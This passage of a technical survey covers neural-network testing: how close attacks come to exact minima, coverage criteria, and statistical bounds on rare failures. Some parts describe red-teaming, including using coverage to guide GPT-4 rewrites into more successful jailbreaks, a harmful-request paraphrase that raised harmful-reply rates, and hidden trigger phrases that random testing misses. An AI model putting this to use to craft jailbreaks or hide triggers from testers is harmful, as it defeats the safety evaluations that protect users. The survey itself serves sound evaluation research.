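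With text, even a reported success may be wrong, because whether a reply is harmful is a matter of judgement. One attack that Ehghaghi and colleagues present as successful ends with a reply about sharing open-source software, which is legal and useful, but their automatic judge labelled it unsafe. Labelling a harmful reply safe would hide a real failure, and the judge's program recorded a reply as safe whenever it could not interpret the verdict.

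### How close attacks come to the exact answer

The compute needed for a gradient attack grows linearly because the tester decides in advance when to stop, but determining for certain whether an attack exists is NP-complete. Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved this in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* for the standard case, in which every pixel may change by up to ε and a ReLU classifier's predicted class must stay the same. Earlier proofs allowed more general specifications.

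Marro and Lombardi also proved that deciding whether a classifier can be made robust is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, like trigger detection, even for a single image. The problem is to decide whether some allowed choice of parameters keeps the classifier's answer the same for every altered version of the image. (Without limits on the parameters, a network that gives every image the same answer would be an easy solution.) An attacker only has to decide whether one altered version changes the answer, so guaranteed robust training is strictly harder than finding an attack, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

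Marro and Lombardi suggest that this helps explain why researchers keep breaking each other's defences. It may, but like the other hardness results, it concerns only the worst case. Much of the pattern could arise simply because an attacker needs only one failure and can study the finished defence first, while the developer must protect many inputs without making the classifier less accurate.

The imbalance does not apply to every defence. Marro and Lombardi describe one, called Counter-Attack, that leaves the classifier unchanged and attacks each input as it arrives. If the attack finds an image within ε of the input that the classifier labels differently, Counter-Attack flags the input for a person or a slower system to examine. Suppose somebody alters a picture of a 7 by less than ε so that the classifier reads it as a 1. The original picture is within ε of the altered one and gets a different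 label, so an exact attack on the altered picture will always find at least one such image, and the altered picture will be flagged.

To fool this defence, an attacker has to make a change larger than ε that produces an image whose surroundings all get the same wrong answer. Finding such a change is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, while running the defence is only NP-hard, so in the worst case the defender now has the easier problem. In practice, a change much larger than ε would probably succeed easily. Replacing the exact attack inside the defence with a 100-step gradient attack would lose the guarantee, and each answer would still take about 200 times as much computation as the classifier alone. The defence would also flag many genuine images if the classifier was not already very robust.

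Whether a quick attack is good enough depends on how close it comes to finding the smallest change to an image that alters a network's answer. Marro and Lombardi measured this on about 2,200 handwritten digits and 2,300 small colour photographs. For each kind of image they trained nine networks, with between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, using ordinary training and two forms of adversarial training. They ran seven attacks on every image, including projected gradient descent and random noise, and kept the smallest change that altered the network's answer. They then used a mixed-integer solver to find the true minimum.

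The best attack found changes that were on average 4.1 per cent larger than the smallest change that would fool the network for digits, and 2.2 per cent larger for photographs. If the smallest such change is 0.0100, an attack that overestimates it by 4 per cent finds one of 0.0104. The attack would be misleading only if the limit on the change were between those two values, when it would wrongly suggest that the network is robust. For 98 per cent of the photographs and 80 per cent of the digits, the gap was smaller than one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

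More computation made little difference. A faster set of attacks, which took about eight hours on a desktop computer, came almost as close, at 4.7 and 2.0 per cent. The main experiment, including the exact solver and test runs, took about 45,000 core-hours on a computing cluster. Using several attacks helped more than running each for longer, because one attack can succeed where another gets stuck.

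This is the best evidence that a failed attack can indicate robustness. If several strong attacks all fail at a distance well beyond the limit that matters, a small network of this kind is probably robust within that limit. This isn't guaranteed, because an average error of a few per cent can hide a large error on a particular image. Marro and Lombardi also excluded the 12 per cent of digits and 16 per cent of photographs for which the solver failed to find the exact minimum, and attacks may do worst on those images. The networks were weak classifiers as well, with the ordinarily trained ones labelling only about half the photographs correctly. Nobody can repeat the comparison on a model with billions of parameters, because no solver can find the exact minimums for a model that large.

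## Coverage criteria: what they count and whether they find errors

When an attack finds nothing, the tester wants to know how much of the network the search reached. Programmers can measure how much of an ordinary program their tests run, and since 2017 researchers have tried to develop similar measures, called coverage criteria, for neural networks. The simpler criteria take little computation and give a rough idea of how varied a set of tests is, but the evidence that they help find errors is weak.

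### From statements to neurons

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that run in at least one test. If a payroll program has a line for employees who join on 29 February and no test includes such an employee, that line never runs and a mistake in it goes unnoticed. Branch coverage is the share of outcomes at the program's decision points, such as the "yes" and "no" of each "if", that occur in at least one test. Measuring either one also produces a list of the statements or outcomes that the tests missed, each of which suggests a test to write.

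The program that runs a network consists of a few loops that multiply, add and apply the ReLU. Its main decision is whether a total is positive, and every ReLU uses the same line of code for this. One input normally runs every statement and takes both branches, so a single test gives 100 per cent code coverage however badly the network behaves. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, therefore based their criteria on the network's structure rather than its code.

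A network's weights hold what it has learned, so coverage criteria use the values those weights produce. Coverage researchers call each unit that produces such a value a neuron. A typical criterion defines a list of targets, and coverage is the share of them that the tests have reached. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that such a measure should keep three properties of software coverage: adding a test should never lower it, the order of the tests should not affect it, and it should have a known maximum so that testers can tell when to stop.

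### What the main criteria count

Neuron coverage, introduced with the testing tool DeepXplore in 2017, has one target per neuron. A test reaches the target if the neuron's output exceeds a threshold. The coverage figure depends heavily on that threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a six-neuron example in which the same outputs produce 67 per cent coverage with a threshold of 0 and 17 per cent with a threshold of 0.75.

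DeepGauge, a set of criteria from 2018, is finer. One criterion, multisection coverage, divides the range of each neuron's output on the training data into k sections and counts the sections that the tests reach, so n neurons give nk targets. One input can reach at most one section per neuron, so almost all single tests get the same score, as *DeepGini* (2019) points out. Another criterion, boundary coverage, counts outputs below or above the training range, which gives two targets per neuron.

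Safety standards for aircraft software require a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for the most critical programs. The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the decision "a and b", the cases (true, true), (false, true) and (true, false) are enough. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun et al., 2018) adapts this idea to pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. To cover a pair, a tester needs two inputs between which both neurons switch on or off, while every other neuron in the earlier layer stays on or stays off. The paper proves that neuron coverage is a weaker requirement.

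Two natural images rarely differ in the state of just one neuron in a layer, so the tester usually has to construct such a pair of images. In a ReLU network, the tester can search for the second image with a linear program if it also keeps the earlier layers' activation pattern fixed. This takes at least one linear program for each pair of neurons, and two layers of 1,000 neurons each have a million pairs.

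DeepCT (2019) counts the on-off combinations of every group of t neurons in a layer, known as t-way combinations. The most detailed criterion of this kind would count full activation patterns. A network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ of these patterns, though the bound on linear regions can be much lower when the network has few inputs. The table shows the number of targets for a network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons each.

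| Criterion | Number of targets | In the example network |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | n | 10,000 |
| Boundary coverage | 2n | 20,000 |
| Multisection coverage | nk | 1 million for k = 100 |
| Pairs across adjacent layers | product of the two layer sizes, summed over layers | 9 million |
| Two-way combinations | 4 for each pair in a layer | 20 million |
| Three-way combinations | 8 for each trio in a layer | 13 billion |
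| Full activation patterns | up to 2ⁿ | up to 2 × 10³⁰¹⁰ |

### Full coverage of a faulty network

The two-neuron network from the discussion of verifiers shows how tests can achieve full coverage and still miss an error. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, its neurons are a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x − 0.5), and its output is a − 2b. Suppose the specification now limits the output to at most 0.45. The output peaks at 0.5 when x = 0.5 and exceeds the limit for every x between 0.45 and 0.55.

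The input x = 1 switches both neurons on, so it alone gives 100 per cent neuron coverage with a threshold of 0. Multisection coverage with k = 4 splits a's range of 0 to 1 into four sections of 0.25 and b's range of 0 to 0.5 into four of 0.125, which makes eight targets.

| Test x | a | b | Output | Neuron coverage so far | Sections covered so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 8 |
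| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 8 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 2 of 2 | 5 of 8 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2 of 2 | 7 of 8 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2 of 2 | 8 of 8 |

Five tests, the fewest possible, bring both criteria to 100 per cent, but every output is acceptable, so the tests miss the violation. Five random inputs would have had a 23 per cent chance of finding it, and fifty a 92 per cent chance. If the sections were small enough, full coverage would require a test in the faulty interval, but the tester cannot tell from the criterion how small they need to be.

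Full coverage of activation patterns can be impossible because some patterns can never occur. Two neurons have four conceivable patterns, but b can't be on while a is off, so coverage can't exceed 75 per cent. In a larger network, the tester doesn't know which targets are impossible. Deciding whether any permitted input can push a given neuron above its threshold is the reachability problem, which is NP-complete. A tester who sees 90 per cent neuron coverage may therefore need a verifier to find out whether the tests missed the other 10 per cent of neurons or no permitted input can activate them.

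### What coverage costs

To measure coverage, the tester runs the model on every test and records what its neurons do. The run takes the usual 2N FLOPs per token, where N is the number of parameters. For neuron coverage, the recording adds one comparison and one bit of memory per neuron, which is negligible next to the run itself. Poor programming can still make the coverage calculation slow. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, found that calculating coverage took over 80 per cent of testing time with existing tools. Rewriting the calculations as matrix operations made them more than 100 times faster.

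Criteria that compare tests with the training data need far more computing resources. To find each neuron's exact range, the tester has to run the model on all of that data. This preparation alone would take a third as much computation as the original training, even though it needs only forward passes. For this reason, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, ruled out multisection and boundary coverage for language models. They also ruled out surprise coverage, which measures how far the model's internal values on a test lie from its values on the training examples. Storing the internal values for 8,000 requests took 5.2 terabytes, or about 650 megabytes per request.

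The cost can also grow with the square of the number of tests or neurons. To check pairs across layers, a program compares tests with each other, and a set of 5,000 tests has about 12.5 million pairs. Yuan and colleagues' own criterion, Neural Coverage or NLC, records how every two neurons in a layer vary together. For a layer of 16,384 neurons, this takes

$$16{,}384^2 = 268{,}435{,}456 \approx 2.7\times10^8$$

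entries, or about a gigabyte at four bytes each. A model with 100 such layers would need 107 gigabytes, compared with about 200 kilobytes for neuron coverage. Storing each pair only once halves the memory for NLC. The arithmetic is more manageable, because updating the entries for one test takes about as much as processing one token in a layer with 16,384 inputs and outputs.

### Too easy to fill, or impossible

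Criteria that take little computation tend to reach their maximum quickly. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites an experiment in which 25 random inputs brought neuron coverage close to 100 per cent, and reports that further tests still found errors after coverage was complete. Full coverage therefore doesn't show whether a set of tests is good. Raising the threshold delays this problem, but the coverage figure then depends on an arbitrary choice of threshold. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that the original test images covered 95 per cent of one 56-layer image classifier at a threshold of 0 and 1.3 per cent at 0.75.

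Very fine criteria fail in the opposite way, by treating nearly every input as new. Zhou and colleagues tried one that records which neuron has the highest output in each layer. Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, has 32 attention layers with 4,096 outputs each, so there are about 4 × 10¹¹⁵ possible patterns. Each of 1,500 ordinary requests produced a different pattern. Adding paraphrases of 500 of those requests produced 495 more patterns, so the criterion measured little more than the number of tests.

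Between these extremes, a tester can choose a threshold or number of sections that leaves room for improvement. The coverage percentage depends on that choice, so it is meaningful only in comparison with another set of tests on the same model with the same settings.

### Early doubts

The first researchers to study coverage found that adding adversarial examples to a test set raised its coverage, and they took this as a sign that coverage tracks errors. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li, Ma and colleagues argued that coverage rises because adversarial examples are spread throughout the small regions that fine criteria define, while natural examples occupy very few of them. A search for adversarial examples therefore covers new regions as it finds errors, but it finds the errors because it is looking for them, not because it covers new regions.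 *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the result of a similar investigation.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the link more directly by deliberately raising neuron coverage. They attacked eight image networks with two gradient methods, adding a term to the loss that rewarded more even activity across neurons. The networks had between 478 and 563,210 neurons and either recognised digits, recognised objects or steered a car. They varied the weight of the added term and other settings to produce 2,095 test sets of 100 images each.

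For each network, attack and threshold, they calculated the correlation between a test set's neuron coverage and the share of its images that fooled the network. Only 2 of the 64 correlations were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. Both strongly positive correlations came from one attack on the same ten-layer digit classifier. On a five-layer version, the same attack and thresholds gave correlations of −0.23 and −0.18.

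Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. Naturalness fell as coverage rose in 44 of 64 results, and only one result was strong in the opposite direction.

The design probably exaggerates the harm, because the attack was optimized for two goals at once. The average success rate fell from 65 to 35 per cent as the weight on even activity rose from 0 to 100,000, but almost any competing goal could have lowered it. Harel-Canada and colleagues interpret the results as evidence against using neuron coverage as a target. The results support that conclusion, but not the stronger claim that high coverage makes tests worse.

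A tester could guide the search with coverage instead of the loss. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared this approach with gradient attacks. Coverage-driven search was less effective, according to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022).

### The defence of coverage

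Yuan and colleagues accepted much of this criticism but blamed the existing criteria rather than the idea of coverage. A statement that never runs has no effect on a program's result, whereas a neuron below the threshold can still affect the network's answer. Neurons in a layer also vary together, so treating them as separate units discards information. Yuan and colleagues proposed looking at how the outputs of a whole layer are distributed. For a layer with m neurons, NLC adds up the sizes of all the variances and covariances and divides by the number of entries:

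$$\mathrm{NLC} = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big|\mathrm{cov}(n_i,n_j)\big|$$

NLC then adds the values for all layers. In the paper's experiments, NLC rose with the variety of the tests and their ability to reveal errors. Using it to guide changes to inputs also exposed more errors, and more varied ones.

Kim and colleagues object that NLC lacks the properties a coverage measure needs. If a neuron outputs 10 and −10 on two tests, its variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the tester has only gained information. Yuan and colleagues avoid such drops by ignoring any test that would reduce the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with outputs of 5 and −5 come first, all four count and the result is 62.5. If they come last, they are ignored and the result is 100. When Kim and colleagues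 shuffled real test images 20 times, the lowest value was up to 10.42 per cent below the highest.

NLC also has no maximum, and over 89 per cent of its value came from the last layer in every case they examined. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the sum with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume the outputs occupy. But the determinant is always zero unless there are more tests than neurons, so a layer of 16,384 neurons would need at least 16,385 tests for the determinant to be above zero.

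Kim and colleagues also question the evidence for NLC. Yuan and colleagues had ranked some test sets in advance and judged criteria by whether they reproduced the ranking. They assumed, for example, that ordinary test images should score higher than images with small adversarial changes that leave the network's answer the same. Kim and colleagues made 101 deliberately flawed versions of an image classifier. The ordinary images exposed 44 of them and the altered images exposed 46. The difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but it doesn't support the assumed ranking.

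### Coverage on language models

Zhou and colleagues applied five coverage criteria to four language models with 125 million to 27 billion parameters. They started with 1,500 ordinary requests, then added 500 paraphrases, 500 plainly harmful requests, or 500 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They argued that coverage under a good criterion should rise little for paraphrases and a lot for jailbreaks. The table shows the average rise in the attention layers.

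| Criterion | 500 paraphrases | 500 harmful requests | 500 jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 3.2% | 6.2% | 15.2% |
| Neurons that reach a layer's top ten | 7.5% | 11.3% | 17.4% |
| Patterns of top neurons | 33.0% | 24.6% | 33.0% |
| Clusters of similar internal values | 24.1% | 23.3% | 45.9% |
| NLC | 2.8% | 1.7% | 44.0% |

Neuron coverage and the top-ten criterion behaved as hoped fairly consistently across models. NLC looks better on average, but its rise for jailbreaks ranged from 5 to 109 per cent. Results also depended on where coverage was measured, and in the feed-forward layers neuron coverage rose by only 3 per cent for jailbreaks. The difference between jailbreaks and paraphrases was usually clearest at the last token of the request, so a tester can measure coverage before the model generates a reply.

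These results show that jailbreaks activate different neurons from ordinary requests, but not that coverage detects failures. Jailbreak templates are unusual texts, and none of the test sets contained harmless requests in the same templates. The largest rise in neuron coverage, 24 per cent, was in Pythia-12B, which has no safety training to get around. This suggests that coverage rose at least partly because of the style of the prompts.

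Zhou and colleagues also used coverage to guide the search for new jailbreaks. Another model, GPT-4, repeatedly rewrote five starting prompts, and the researchers kept the version that raised coverage most. In the fifth round they recorded 32 successful prompts, compared with 12 when they chose versions at random. This is encouraging, but the trial was small, tested only one model, and didn't compare coverage with a search guided by how close the target model comes to complying.

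### Errors or just new inputs

A fair test of coverage has to separate inputs that cause errors from inputs that are merely new. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, did this for transformers such as BERT (110 million parameters), T5 (220 million) and LLaMA (7 billion). They started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly and made small changes to letters or words to produce two altered sets, one where the model's answer stayed the same and one where it became wrong. For example, changing "How" to "Htow" in a question did not change the answer, while changing "medicine" to "medicwne" reversed it.

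Adding the error-causing texts raised coverage considerably. For BERT, boundary coverage went from about 50 per cent to about 70. But the harmless changes raised coverage by nearly as much, so the increase is not strong evidence that the criterion responds to errors. The table gives the increases, in percentage points, for decoder-only models, the type behind most chatbots.

| Criterion | Harmless changes | Error-causing changes |
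|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Multisection coverage, k = 100 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Outputs above the training range | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| Causal coverage | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Causal coverage is the share of connections between neurons whose influence can be detected statistically from the tests. Across all models and criteria, the error-causing texts added only 0.32 per cent more coverage than the harmless ones (0.28 per cent by another calculation in the paper). Most of the increase in coverage came from the texts being new.

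Some relative differences were larger than the average. For decoder-only models, error-causing texts added about twice as much neuron coverage as harmless changes at the highest threshold, and repeated samples indicate that the difference was not due to chance. In the other two types of transformer, the difference was only 0.2 percentage points. Even the larger difference would be hard to use, because a tester who sees coverage rise by 4 points can't tell whether the rise came from errors or just from having more tests. NLC did worst, falling in all 13 comparisons when error-causing texts were added, because many of them were close to texts already in the set and reduced the overall spread.

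Ren and colleagues found better results for diversity when they compared the original texts with sets made by slightly altering a small sample of them many times. In 26 of 33 combinations of model and criterion setting, coverage was highest for the original set, lower for a larger set of altered texts, and lowest for a smaller one. The same ranking held in 18 of 22 combinations for translation and summarisation. Ren and colleagues took the expected ranking from Yuan and colleagues, so the objection from Kim and colleagues, who showed that copies of 100 well-chosen images can preserve most of a test set's variety, applies here too.

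The results for categories are easier to interpret. Ren and colleagues measured coverage on three sets of texts: 2,500 from one category, the same 2,500 plus another 2,500 from that category, and 2,500 from each of two categories. Coverage rose in that order, as expected, in 30 of 33 combinations. For BERT, neuron coverage at the highest threshold was 59 per cent for the first set, 68 per cent for the second and 83 per cent for the third. If the texts already have labels, counting the categories gives the same information without running the model.

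### Guiding the search for errors

Ren and colleagues also tested whether coverage helps generate failures. They started with 1,000 texts and altered them at random to produce 10,000 new ones. In the guided versions, the program kept altering any text that raised coverage.

| Guidance | Texts that caused errors, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
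| Outputs above the training range | 1,801 |
| All three | 2,045 |

Guiding the search with all three criteria raised the share of error-causing texts from 15.89 to 20.45 per cent, a gain of 4.56 percentage points, or 29 per cent more errors. The paper's introduction gives the gain as 3.35 per cent, but the counts in its results support 4.56 points. Neuron coverage alone made almost no difference.

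It is unclear whether that is worth the computation, because the paper reports about 265 seconds for the combined search on classification tasks and 7,702 seconds on text-generation tasks, but gives no time for the unguided search. Random alteration, with its success rate of 15.89 per cent, would need about 2,900 more texts to find the 456 extra errors. Guidance would bring no gain if the tester could produce and check those texts in the time the coverage calculations took.

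The findings were similar for models with 110 million to 7 billion parameters. This is some evidence that the criteria don't become useless as models grow, but a trillion-parameter model is more than 100 times as large as the largest one tested.

### Uses of a coverage figure

The best-supported use of coverage is choosing varied tests. A developer who can pay people to label only 1,000 of 100,000 texts could use it to avoid picking too many of one kind. Coverage can also help remove duplicates. Zhou and colleagues set a minimum amount by which a new request had to raise neuron coverage. This cut-off correctly marked 73 to 92 per cent of paraphrases as redundant on three models and kept 78 to 98 per cent of jailbreaks.

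Coverage seems less suited to ranking tests by how likely they are to reveal an error. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) found coverage-based ranking neither effective nor efficient. The evidence also doesn't support a rule such as "stop testing at 95 per cent", or treating high coverage as evidence that a model is safe.

Testers can also measure coverage of inputs, which doesn't require access to the model's neurons. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, argue for using such measures alongside structural ones, which can take a lot of computation to redo every time a developer changes the model. For a chatbot, a tester might list 20 topics, 5 languages, 4 kinds of user and 3 lengths of conversation. There are 1,200 full combinations but only 287 pairs, such as medicine and Spanish. Covering every pair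 takes at least 100 conversations, regardless of the model's size. A missing pair also has an obvious meaning, unlike a neuron whose activation never exceeds 0.75.

Kim and colleagues describe a 2023 method, input distribution coverage, that uses a separate network to compress each input into a few features and then counts which combinations of features the tests include. They report that this coverage correlates strongly with fault detection, which is some evidence that the approach finds faults. Like a hand-written list of features, the method depends on the features capturing the differences that matter. One conversation about medicine in Spanish covers that combination of topic and language, but the model could still give dangerous advice in another conversation with the same combination.

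## Sampling and probability bounds for rare failures

Random testing can estimate how often a model fails, which coverage figures don't do. A tester draws inputs at random, counts the failures and calculates an upper limit on the failure rate. The number of trials needed depends on how rare a failure the tester wants to rule out, not on the size of the model. Very rare failures require an impractical number of trials, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate or bound probabilities too small for ordinary sampling to measure.

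### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a share p of inputs and a tester draws n inputs independently. The chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent limit is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A thousand clean trials give a limit of 0.3 per cent. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million inputs takes about 3 million clean trials, and at that rate a service with a billion queries a day could still have up to 1,000 failures daily. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the tester would need 3 billion clean trials, which is three days of the service's entire traffic.

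A single failure among the n trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n. If the developer then changes the model to fix the failure, the old trials don't count towards the new version. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) uses a two-sided version of the calculation, which also gives a lower limit. For a run with no failures, this version raises the upper limit to 3.7/n, and the lower limit is zero however long the run.

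Testing for moderately rare failures takes little computation compared with training. If each trial involves 300 tokens, a dense model with a trillion parameters needs 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per trial, or 1.8 × 10²¹ for 3 million trials. That is about 0.0015 per cent of the computation needed to train the model on 20 trillion tokens. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion would take 1.5 per cent of the training computation, and ruling out one in a trillion would take 15 times the training computation. A person or an automated system also has to judge every reply, and a judge that misses half of all failures doubles the number of trials needed.

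Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* is the classic statement of the problem. Aircraft engineers may require a critical system to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years with one copy of the system or 340 years with a thousand. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing cannot establish such a rate in any practical amount of time. They also rejected the idea of running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure probabilities, because this is valid only if the programs fail independently, and confirming independence would itself take an infeasible amount of testing.

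### When the inputs in use differ from the test inputs

The limit 3/n applies only if inputs in use follow the same distribution as the test inputs, and an attacker deliberately chooses inputs that don't. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains one particular 20-token phrase out of 10¹⁰⁰ possible ones. A tester who draws prompts at random will almost certainly not find it. The resulting limit will be correct for random prompts, but an attacker who knows the phrase can make the model fail every time.

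Ordinary differences in wording can matter nearly as much. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 25 plain paraphrases, without jailbreaks, of each of 309 harmful requests. They estimated that Phi-4 would respond harmfully to a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes about once in a million attempts, but the estimate for the worst paraphrase ("How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?") was 19 per cent.

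The replies are random too, since a language model normally picks each token by chance. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is, and at temperature zero the model always takes the most likely token. For each of 313 harmful requests, Angell and colleagues compared one reply at temperature zero with 10,000 replies at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one try | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
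|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test with one reply per request would therefore miss most of the requests that can produce harm. But the figures in the last column may be too high, because an automatic judge labelled the replies. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, 63 per cent of requests would show at least one "harmful" reply even if the model never produced any. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge's error rate was well below that, at least on Olmo's replies, but a judge's rare mistakes distort estimates most when real failures are also rare.

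### Randomized smoothing

Random samples can also support a guarantee against an attacker who can make only small changes to the input. The best-known method is randomized smoothing, as formulated in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). It turns an existing image classifier into a "smoothed" one. To label an image, the smoothed classifier makes many copies, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the original classifier on each copy and returns the most common label.

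A small change to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share of copies with each answer can't change much. If the most common answer has a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer after every change of length less than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. For example, if p = 0.977 and σ = 0.25, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2 and R is 0.5.

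The tester doesn't know p and must estimate a lower bound for it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1 per cent chance that the bound was wrong. The method treats the network as a black box, so the number of undecided ReLUs doesn't affect it, and the computation grows only in proportion to that of a forward pass. They could therefore certify a full-sized classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The classifier labelled 49 per cent of the test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5.

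The number of samples still limits the certified radius R. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the lower limit for p is only 0.99993, so R cannot exceed 3.8σ. A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies. Adding more noise increases R but makes the images harder to recognise. A radius of 0.5 is also small for an image with 150,528 colour values, because an attacker who changes all of them equally can change each by only a third of a brightness step. The certificate covers the smoothed classifier and not the original, so the operator has to run many noisy copies for every answer.

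Researchers still use randomized smoothing and have extended it to language models. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) cites certificates of this general kind that cover changes to a prompt's tokens or to the vectors that represent them. Such a certificate would usually not cover a jailbreak that rewrites the whole request.

### Estimating robustness from a fitted curve

*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) estimates what share of small input changes alter a language model's answer when it acts as a classifier, without giving a formal guarantee. Its method, RoMA, produces up to 1,000 variants of a sentence by replacing words with others of similar meaning, and records the model's confidence in the runner-up label for each. If these values don't follow a normal distribution, RoMA transforms them so that they do. It then uses the fitted curve to calculate how often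 the runner-up would become the model's answer.

Exact counting is #P-complete in general, but on networks small enough for it, the estimates were within 1 per cent of the true figure. For aircraft networks on which exact counting hadn't finished after 24 hours, RoMA took under 16 minutes. Levy and colleagues also found that robustness varied between categories within the same task, so an average for the whole task can hide a weak category.

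An error of 1 per cent is acceptable for comparing models but too large for establishing that failures are rare. The fitted curve can give failure probabilities much smaller than sampling can confirm. Suppose confidence in the runner-up averages 0.2 across variants, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and must reach 0.5 to change the answer. That is six standard deviations above the mean, which has a probability of about one in a billion under a normal distribution. But if one variant in 10,000 triggers different behaviour, a sample of 1,000 will probably include no such variant, and the curve will appear to fit just as well.

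### Making rare outputs common

Importance sampling is a more principled way to go below the sampling limit. The tester samples from a second distribution in which failures are common, then corrects for having done so. Each failure counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the second distribution. For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 replies from a deliberately unsafe model are harmful, and the original model is 100,000 times less likely to produce each of them. The estimated failure rate is

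$$\frac{100 \times 10^{-5}}{1000} = 10^{-6},$$

from a thousand samples instead of millions.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton tested this idea on transformers with one, two and four layers. They drew random inputs from eight simple distributions, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code, and estimated how often a given token would be the model's top choice. They selected tokens for which this probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To find the true values, they ran 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs, but they allowed each estimation method only 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model.

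Two of their methods used gradients to find inputs that favoured the target token, much as a GCG attack does. Another, called Quadratic Logit Decomposition, recorded the model's final internal vector for each of a set of random inputs, split each vector into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part. With 65,536 inputs, this produces 4.3 billion artificial vectors. The method estimates the probability of the target token as the share of these vectors that would produce it, without searching for failures. The calculation assumes that the two parts vary independently.

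Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, followed by the recombination method and then ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still see a reason to pursue methods that don't search for failures. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input with a particular output, so importance sampling would return zero. But it would be easy to estimate the probability of that output by treating the hash as random.

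Later work weakened the result for importance sampling. Wu and Hilton's error measure is infinite when an estimate is zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often gives zero for the rarest tokens because the search finds no input that produces them. The recombination method avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

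Parulekar and Liu's own method divides one very rare event into a series of common ones. It starts with many internal vectors, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If half survive each of 20 rounds, the estimated probability is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. On the same three models, its estimates were centred closer to the truth than those of the recombination method but were more scattered. The recombination method is better if underestimating a danger is much worse than overestimating it, because it errs on the high side. The true values are themselves rough for the rarest events, since an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion samples.

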